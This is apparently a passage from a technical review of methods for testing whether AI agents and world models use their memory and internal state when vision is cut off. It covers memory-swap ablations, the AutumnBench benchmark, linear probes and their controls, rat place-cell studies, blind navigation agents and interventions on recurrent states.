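### Swapping in the wrong memory

Researchers often test a memory module by switching it off and measuring how much worse the model gets. That shows whether the module helps, but not whether the model uses what is stored in it. Tiwari, Bhalla and colleagues (2026), in *Does Video Memory Use What It Retrieves?*, replaced the retrieved memory with a wrong one, leaving everything else as it was, and calculated how much of the benefit remained:

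(score with the wrong memory − score with no memory content) / (score with the correct memory − score with no memory content).

A value near 1 means the wrong memory works as well as the correct one. The three systems in the table gave very different results.

| System | Replacement | Result |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, with an added memory | An average of memories from training | Essentially all of the benefit remained on two datasets, and about 70% on a third |
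| WorldMem, which generates Minecraft video | Another place on the same journey | 94.1% of the benefit remained |
| WorldMem | A different journey in a different landscape | 43.7% remained |
| SAM 2, which outlines a chosen object in a video | A different object | The accuracy score fell from 0.926 to 0.182 |

DINO-WM performed better with a typical memory, regardless of what that memory contained. WorldMem used its memory for the general look of the journey, but hardly for the particular place. However, its score compares images pixel by pixel, which may give little weight to a small object in the wrong position. SAM 2 depended on the correct memory. When an object came back into view after an absence of at least five frames, the wrong memory reduced the score from 0.459 to zero.

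If an agent does better with its memory module on while its vision is off, the experimenter should also test it with a memory from a different maze. If it still does better than with no memory, at least part of the benefit doesn't come from knowing the current maze. The most useful wrong memory for testing prediction would come from a run in the same maze where the food rolled the other way. An agent that uses the remembered movement should search on the wrong side.

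### WorldTest and AutumnBench

A hidden ball tests one prediction about one object. Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, proposed a broader procedure called WorldTest. An agent first explores an environment for as long as it likes, with no reward. It then faces a new task in a modified version of that environment, and its score depends only on what it does there. AutumnBench applies this procedure to 43 small grid worlds, with three tasks in each, making 129 in all:

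- In masked-frame prediction, the agent watches a sequence with parts of the picture covered and chooses the missing part of the last frame from six options.
- In change detection, one of the world's rules changes partway through, and the agent must report when. It gets partial credit for a late answer and none for an early one.
- In planning, the agent must bring part of the grid into a given arrangement.

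The covered frames most closely resemble a dark interval, because the agent has to work out what happened where it couldn't see. Each world has unfamiliar rules, so an agent can't rely on having watched many similar balls roll.

Humans scored 90.2%, based on 517 people. The best of the five AI models in the original comparison, o3, scored 27.5%. Warrier and colleagues later tested Claude Opus 4.6, which scored 39.9% overall, with 44.2% on masked frames, 19.8% on change detection and 55.8% on planning. Guessing would give about 17% on masked frames. Newer models are considerably stronger, so these scores are probably out of date.

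Twenty people attempted each problem, and the researchers used the 80th-percentile score as the human figure to allow for participants who made little effort, so it doesn't represent a typical person. On a problem with only right and wrong answers, humans get full marks if five of the 20 succeed. Each AI model had a single attempt. The gap is large enough that humans were probably still well ahead of the models in the study, but by less than the headline figures indicate.

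Some of the models' failures began before the test, since an agent can't learn a rule it has never seen in action. On average, people triggered 92.5% of a world's rules at least once while exploring, and the original five models triggered between 69.3% and 82.5%. Waiting is the obvious way to find out how a world changes by itself. People spent about a quarter of their actions on waiting or restarting the world, compared with less than 7% for every model.

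Warrier and colleagues also built an agent with access to the true rules of every world. It still did significantly worse than people on all three tasks, so even a perfect model is not enough if the agent doesn't use it well.

### Checks before blaming a missing model

Before concluding that an agent failed because it lacked a world model, an experimenter should confirm that it saw the setup, could do the task with the lights on, and had a way to show what it knew. In the rolling-food task, the experimenter can confirm that the agent saw the setup by checking its recorded images for at least two different frames that show the food before the lights went off. The experimenter can check much of the rest by testing the agent on four versions of the same layout.

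| | Transparent wall | Opaque wall |
|---|---|---|
| Lights on throughout | The agent can see the food and only has to reach it | The agent sees the food disappear and must remember where |
| Lights off while the food rolls | The food is visible again when the lights return | The agent must predict where the food went |

If the agent fails with the lights on and a transparent wall, it can't reach the food even when it sees it, and its other failures are weak evidence about its memory or predictions. If it fails only in the versions with a dark interval, including the one with a transparent wall, the interruption itself is the problem, perhaps because the black frames are unfamiliar. The most informative pattern is success in every version except the one with both darkness and an opaque wall. As with the branches of a junction, each version should use both sides of the arena equally often,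 and the walls should be identical.

These checks can reverse the interpretation of a score. Suppose an agent chooses between two walls and goes to the correct one first in 36 of 100 dark runs, which looks worse than guessing. In 30 runs it was facing the wrong way when the food rolled, and in another 25 it couldn't reach the food in the matching run with the lights on and a transparent wall. If all 36 successes came from the other 45 runs, its success rate there is 80%, and an agent that guessed between the walls would score that high in fewer than one in 10,000 experiments. The experimenter must decide which runs to exclude using only the setup and the lit runs, because excluding runs based on how they went in the dark could make any agent look good.

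## Reading the agent's internal state while vision is off

Disturbing an agent while its vision is off can help show whether it tracks its position or follows a stored list of moves, but only if the agent performs well enough for its responses to be interpretable. An agent that walks past the food may have lost track of its position, or it may have tracked its position and then chosen badly. With an artificial agent, the experimenter can look for the position directly in its network, because every number there is available at every step, even when vision is off.

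In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) compared agents' success with what their networks represented. The agents watched a stream of symbols and chose about half of them, while the rest were random. Each symbol updated the state of a machine, and the agent earned a reward only if the machine finished in an accepting state. In one task, the machine tracked whether the number of 1s so far was odd or even. The agent never saw the machine's state but could work it out from the symbols, much as an agent in a dark maze can work out its position from its moves.

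One agent had to make the symbols end in 1000. It earned only 41% of the best achievable reward, although a probe could read the machine's state from the agent's network quite well. Another agent had to produce a valid barcode checksum and earned only 18% of the best reward, and the probe did hardly better than always guessing the most common state. So probably only the barcode agent had failed to keep track of the machine.

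Allchin found 106 randomly generated tasks on which the agents' networks represented the state poorly, and the agents earned at least 85% of the best reward on only two of them. But memorising a sequence was useless in these tasks because the symbols were random, so agents may succeed without an internal estimate of position much more often in a familiar maze.

### How a probe works

Experimenters train a probe after the agent has finished learning, and leave the agent's own network unchanged. Suppose h is the list of numbers in the agent's recurrent layer at one step. A linear probe estimates the agent's east–west position as

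w · h + b,

which means that it multiplies each number in h by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. To fit the weights, the experimenter runs the agent through many mazes and saves h at every step, together with the true position from the simulator. The best w and b are those that make the errors smallest. A separate probe estimates the north–south position.

The probe's training data should include dark steps. A network may represent position differently when it has no image, and a probe trained only on lit steps could then fail in the dark even though the network still encoded the position.

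The number of steps taken should also not predict the agent's position in the data. On a single familiar route, the agent is always on the same square after 12 steps, so a probe that seems to read position may be reading a step counter. The experimenter can make position less predictable by starting the agent in different places, holding it still for random periods and making some of its moves fail.

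The probe then needs to be tested in mazes that were not used to train either it or the agent. Holding out random steps from the same runs is not enough, because consecutive steps are nearly identical and the training data would contain close copies of the test data.

The score also needs a sensible starting point. If the agent spends 60% of its dark steps in one corridor, a probe that always names that corridor is right 60% of the time. Allchin therefore reported

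(accuracy − share of the most common answer) / (1 − share of the most common answer).

By this measure, a probe with 70% accuracy in the corridor example scores only 25%.

A probe can score high in new mazes even if the agent's network never worked out the position. In the dark, the agent's position follows from its last lit position and its moves since then. If the network merely stored these, a powerful probe could compute the position itself. One safeguard is to keep the probe simple. Bush and colleagues, for instance, read the Sokoban agent's plans with probes that had only 160 parameters.

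Another comparison is to train the same kind of probe on the agent's raw inputs. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* (2026) describes this for IRIS and DIAMOND, two world models that predict Atari games. It scores probes by R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than always guessing the average. In Breakout, a probe on the raw pixels scored −1.31 for the position of the ball, and probes on both models did far better. In Pong, linear probes on the models scored 0.97 and 0.98. For a dark maze, the raw inputs would be the last lit image and the list of moves since then.

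*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) measured how much a probe can learn by itself. The probes read each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb, from a language model. The control task gave each word in the vocabulary a random label that stayed the same wherever the word appeared, so a probe could learn the labels only by memorising them. A linear probe scored 97.2% on parts of speech and 71.2% on the random labels, while a larger probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The larger probe's score on parts of speech is much weaker evidence about the language model, because that probe can learn much more by itself.

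In a dark maze, an experimenter could label each possible sequence of the agent's last four moves with a random square. With three possible moves, there are 81 sequences. A probe that learns these labels easily may also be powerful enough to work out positions from a stored list of moves.

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used a different control when they probed world models for physical quantities. They shuffled the correct answers among the examples, which shows how large a probe's errors are when there is nothing to learn. This provides a useful baseline, but it can't reveal whether a probe is computing the answers itself instead of reading them from the network, because shuffling also removes the real relationship between the examples and their answers.

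### Place cells in light and darkness

Neuroscientists have made similar comparisons in animals. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus, a brain region that rats need for spatial learning, fire mainly when the rat is in a particular location. These are called place cells, and the location is called the cell's place field.

In *Spatial Information Content and Reliability of Hippocampal CA1 Neurons*, Markus, Barnes and colleagues (1994) recorded CA1 neurons in five young and seven old rats on an eight-arm maze. On each trial, the rat visited all eight arms for chocolate milk, in a random order set by drawbridges that gave access only to the rat's current arm and the next one. Each session had eight to ten trials, and the room lights were on for every other trial. Half of the sessions began with a dark trial.

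The experimenters removed many of the other cues that rats can use. They masked sounds with a noise generator, rotated the maze by 180° on half of the recording days, and carried each rat into the room in a closed box that they turned on the way. On dark trials, the only light came from a small red lamp on the experimenter, at a wavelength that rats cannot see.

To decide whether a cell had a place field, they calculated how much information each of its spikes gave about the rat's location:

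information = sum over locations i of Pᵢ × (Rᵢ / R) × log₂(Rᵢ / R).

Here Pᵢ is the share of time the rat spent at location i, Rᵢ is the cell's firing rate there, and R is the cell's average rate. A cell that fires equally everywhere gives 0 bits per spike. If a rat divides its time equally between eight arms and a cell fires on only one, each spike gives 3 bits, which is enough to identify one arm out of eight.

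Random bursts of firing can also produce a score above zero. The researchers therefore shifted each cell's spikes in time relative to the rat's path by a random amount, and repeated this 100 times. They counted a place field only if the real score was well above the scores from the shifted spikes. About 1% of cells without a place field would pass this test by chance.

Of the 235 cells, 87 had a place field in at least one condition: 29 in both, 45 only in the light and 13 only in the dark. In total, 74 cells had a field in the light and 42 had one in the dark. The 29 cells with a field in both conditions fired just as often in the dark, but their fields were less precise and less consistent from trial to trial.

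Markus and colleagues suggest that the rats may have learned a separate representation for darkness because they had practiced a lot in both conditions. The 13 cells with fields only in the dark fit this idea but don't prove it. Almost all the cells with a field in the dark had a similar firing pattern in the light, so some of the 13 probably had the same field in the light, but slightly too weak to meet the cut-off for counting as a field.

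The rats also made more errors in the dark. An error meant going back into the arm they had just left, and fewer than 2% of choices overall were errors. Rats with more consistent place cells made fewer errors (r² = 0.55), but the researchers found no link between a rat's errors on a given trial and the quality of its place fields on that trial. The correlation across rats might arise because more attentive rats have better place fields and also make fewer errors. The recordings therefore don't show that the rats used these cells to find their way, and Markus and colleagues note that path integration would have been enough for such an easy task.

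Completing a lit trial first made the firing pattern on that day's first dark trial more similar to the light pattern, even though the rats spent a few minutes in the centre of the maze with the lights on before every session. This result comes from only 19 cells, but an experiment from 1990 is consistent with it. According to Markus and colleagues, Quirk and colleagues let rats explore a lit cylinder for eight minutes and then recorded them there for eight minutes in the dark. Of 24 cells, 22 had place fields in both conditions. The two experiments differed in many other ways, including the shape of the enclosure and the task.

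An artificial agent may form a better internal record of a maze by moving through it than by looking at it from the starting position. Experimenters should therefore report which the agent did before its vision was switched off. They should also train one probe to read the agent's position from steps with vision on and another from steps with vision off, then test each probe on both kinds of step. If only the probe trained with vision off works when vision is off, the network still has the position but represents it differently.

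### Agents that have never seen

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents that never received an image. An agent started in a simulated copy of a real house and had to reach a point such as 5 metres north and 2 metres west of its start. It could move forward 25 cm, turn by 10° or stop, and it had up to 2,000 steps. The test houses were new to it.

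The agents still received their exact position and heading relative to the start, which the simulator calculated by adding up their movements, so they did not need path integration. They also received the goal's coordinates, their own previous action and a signal that they were close to the goal. They received no information about walls and furniture, except that they stopped moving normally when they hit something.

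The table compares the blind agents to a wall-following rule and to an agent that had a depth camera. The rule heads for the goal and follows any wall it hits, with a hint each time about which direction is better. Path efficiency is the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the agent's path, with failures counted as zero.

| Agent | Reached the goal (%) | Path efficiency (%) |
|---|---|---|
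| Blind agent | 95.1 | 62.9 |
| Wall-following rule with hints | 100 | 46.0 |
| Agent with a depth camera | 94.0 | 83.0 |

Training in many houses was essential. When the researchers trained the same kind of agent in one house with fixed coordinates, it learned the shortest paths and succeeded every time in that house, but never in a new one.

The agents relied on a long memory. When the researchers let a trained network use only its latest input, it almost never reached the goal. Its performance kept improving until it could use about the last 1,000 steps, in which an agent travelled 89 metres on average. Limiting a trained network's memory puts it in an unfamiliar situation, which could make the necessary memory look longer than it is. But agents trained with memory limited to 256 steps also did worse than those trained without a limit.

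A linear probe on the network's state predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last action had caused a collision. Ten of the state's 3,072 numbers were enough for 96%. The agents had no touch sensor, so their networks had learned to detect collisions from their other inputs. An agent can do this without a map, by inferring a collision when it tries to move forward and its position doesn't change as expected.

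To test whether the memory contained more than this, the researchers copied a first agent's final memory into a second blind agent, which had the same design and had trained with such memories. The second agent started where the first had started and headed for the same goal, with a path efficiency of 85.0%. It skipped the first agent's detours and sometimes crossed open space where the first agent had not been. It did equally well going from the goal back to the start.

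For comparison, the researchers started other second agents with either an empty memory or the memory of an untrained network that they had led along the first agent's path. Agents given the first agent's memory did better than both, by about 13 percentage points in path efficiency and 4 in success rate. This is a fairer measure of the memory's value than the 22-point gap between the first and second agents, because the researchers left out the 5% of runs in which the first agent failed. Leaving out those runs would by itself raise the first agent's figure from 62.9% to about 66%.

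The second agents took only modest shortcuts through new space. On runs where the first agent had been inefficient, the second agent's path to the goal was on average 0.32 metres from the nearest point on the first agent's path, little more than one forward step. This suggests that the second agents were cutting corners rather than finding new routes.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a decoder to draw a floor plan from an agent's final memory, covering the area within 2.5 metres of its path. They scored each plan by dividing the area where it overlapped the true plan by the total area the two covered. The average score was 32.5% for the memories of trained agents and 12.5% for those of untrained networks. The decoder filled in some of the plan from what houses are usually like. For instance, if an agent had walked along one wall, the decoder tended to draw a parallel wall, as in a corridor.

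The results were mixed for agents with a depth camera. The untrained networks' memories gave slightly better plans than the trained networks' memories by the overlap measure (42.9% against 40.1%), but worse plans by a measure that gives equal weight to open and blocked areas (53.1% against 61.8%). An agent that can always look around may have little reason to store a detailed map. Most agents in tests that switch vision off have learned with it on, so they may have less of a map to use when they lose vision than agents that have always been blind.

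In another experiment, the researchers also set the position sensor to zero, so the second agent had only the first agent's memory and its own previous actions. After training under these conditions, second agents could often reach goals up to 5 metres away. They did better when returning to the first agent's start, probably because they could make progress just by turning round and going forward. The experiment is close to a complete lights-out test. Its result suggests that the memory could guide an agent without vision or position sensing, but only over short distances.

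### Probing for objects out of view

A probe can also look for moving objects, whose positions a network has to predict once they are out of view.

McMillen and Yilmaz (2026), in *Grid or Nodes?*, probed a world model called FloWM in a simulated room where six coloured blocks slide and bounce off the walls. FloWM received 70 camera frames, then predicted the next 70 steps using only the camera's movements. At each of those steps, the probe was used to identify which cell of the floor each block was in. A random guess would be right less than 0.1% of the time.

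FloWM's memory is a grid of 33 × 33 cells, laid out like the floor around the camera. It has five copies of this grid and shifts them at every step to match five built-in velocities: standing still, or moving one cell per step in one of four directions.

The researchers compared two probes. The single-cell probe has 1,282 adjustable numbers for each colour of block and reads each cell separately, so it can find a block only if the memory stores it in the correct cell. The convolutional probe reads the whole grid and has about 7 million adjustable numbers per colour, more than half as many as FloWM has.

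They also ran a simple tracking program that stores each block's position and velocity as numbers. The simulator gave this program almost exact block positions in the first 70 frames and the true positions of the walls, so the tracker's task was much easier than FloWM's. In the table, "in view" means the camera was pointing at the block's location, although no frames arrived during this phase.

| Percentage of blocks found | In view | Out of view |
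|---|---|---|
| FloWM, single-cell probe | 95.7 | 66.1 |
| FloWM, convolutional probe | 96.5 | 88.6 |
| Tracker | 90.9 | 90.8 |

The single-cell probe recovered the positions of 66% of the unseen blocks from FloWM's memory, and the convolutional probe recovered 89%. The convolutional probe may have computed some positions itself. The single-cell probe may be too strict, because it would count a block stored one cell away from its true place as missing. The probes differ in complexity and in how much of the grid they read, so comparing them can't show which difference explains the gap.

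The scores for blocks in view are harder to trust. FloWM draws a predicted frame at each step and writes it back into the part of its memory that the camera is pointing at. When a block came into the camera's view while vision was off, the convolutional probe's accuracy rose from 89.6% to 94.2%, even though FloWM had received no new information about the block. The tracker's accuracy stayed at 90.5%. McMillen and Yilmaz therefore recommend comparing memories on blocks that are out of view.

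The researchers then let the blocks move at other velocities. Of the blocks out of view, FloWM found 72.7% of those that moved at its built-in velocities, but only 3.5% of those that moved diagonally and 4.2% of those that moved two cells per step. Further training on videos with the new velocities raised the scores for diagonal and faster blocks only to 11.0% and 13.0%, and the score for blocks at the built-in velocities fell to 39.1%. FloWM's good score in the original test therefore depended on motion that its designers had built in. The tracker had a similar weakness. It found 4.9% of the faster blocks before the researchers added that speed to its list of allowed speeds, and 93.9% afterwards.

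These videos also show why a probe should be tested on data it wasn't trained on. New probes for the original FloWM model found 93% of the blocks in their training videos but only 6.2% in other videos, so testing on the training videos alone would have made the model seem to track almost every block.

FloWM still found a block 30% of the time at least 100 steps after the block's only appearance, while the tracker, which can't calculate a velocity from one position, almost never did. FloWM seems to have inferred the direction of movement from a single frame, although McMillen and Yilmaz don't know how. Anyone designing a rolling-food test should therefore check whether one frame reveals an object's motion before assuming that it doesn't.

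### Changing the internal state

A probe can show that information is present in an agent's network but not that the agent uses it. With vision off, an agent could encode its position accurately and still follow a stored list of moves. FloWM doesn't choose actions, so probing it can't show whether an agent uses the information to act. The second agents in the blind-navigation study were trained to use the first agents' memories, so their shortcuts don't show how much of that information the first agents had used.

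The experimenter can find out by altering the information and watching what the agent does next. Suppose a probe reads the agent's distance along a dark corridor as w · h + b, and the agent normally turns left after eight squares. Adding

Δ × w / (w · w)

to h raises the probe's reading by exactly Δ. With Δ = 2, an agent that relies on this information should turn two squares early. As in the Sokoban experiments, random changes of the same size provide a control. The link between position and time matters here too. If the probe is really reading a step counter, the same change could make an agent with a stored list of moves skip ahead, and it would also turn early.

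Allchin made this kind of change to agents in the hidden-machine tasks. In seven agents with extra training to predict the machine's state, the change switched the next action to the one the new state called for in 32–68% of cases, compared with 0–21% for random changes. The results were less consistent for five agents trained only for reward, on a task where the symbols had to end in 101. Their rates ranged from 4% to 47%, compared with 4–7% for random changes, and in two of the five the change had no more effect than a random one.

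Those two agents may have represented the state without using it. But a failed intervention is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the network may hold the same information in several places and the intervention may change only one of them. Bush and colleagues had clearer success with a Sokoban agent, where altering the agent's internal plan usually changed its route.

The choice of what to measure after changing the internal state also matters. *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* reports that shifting IRIS's internal state along a probe's direction changed its predictions, and that the size of the change correlated strongly with the size of the shift (r of at least 0.96). This measures how much the predictions changed, but not whether the ball ended up where the shift should have put it.

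Liu and Chen (2026), in *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models*, ran a stricter test. They trained a recurrent network, whose internal state is a list of 192 numbers, to predict the motion of two objects that can collide. Partway through a sequence, they altered that state once, aiming to change one object's velocity in one direction. The network then had to predict the next 12 steps without observations. They compared its predictions with the simulator's output for an object that really had the new velocity.

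To design the alteration, they first recorded how the network's state differed when an object's velocity really changed. They then looked for a few fixed directions that could reproduce most of this difference:

new state = old state + c₁u₁ + c₂u₂ + c₃u₃ + c₄u₄.

The directions u₁ to u₄ are the same every time, and a simple formula calculates the amounts c₁ to c₄ from the objects' current motion and the desired change. Four was the smallest number of directions tried that met all the criteria. The method also succeeded in at least two out of three newly trained networks, which was the standard set in advance.

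However, changes to the network's representation of an object's position failed the controls for specificity, which check that an alteration has the intended effect without disturbing other things. Most experimenters would want to alter position in a lights-out test, so they can't assume the method will work for that purpose. The network had also trained on examples of sudden velocity changes, which may have made its representation of velocity easier to alter.

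An experimenter can swap the agent's whole internal state instead of searching for a direction within it. The agent runs twice through a maze with a junction, once with a sign pointing left and once with it pointing right. A program chooses the same moves in both runs until the agent's vision is switched off. At the first step without vision, the experimenter copies the recurrent state from the "left" run into the "right" run. If the agent now turns left, its internal state determined the choice. The swap doesn't show whether that state contained a map, a memory of the sign or a finished list of moves, because it replaces all of them at once.
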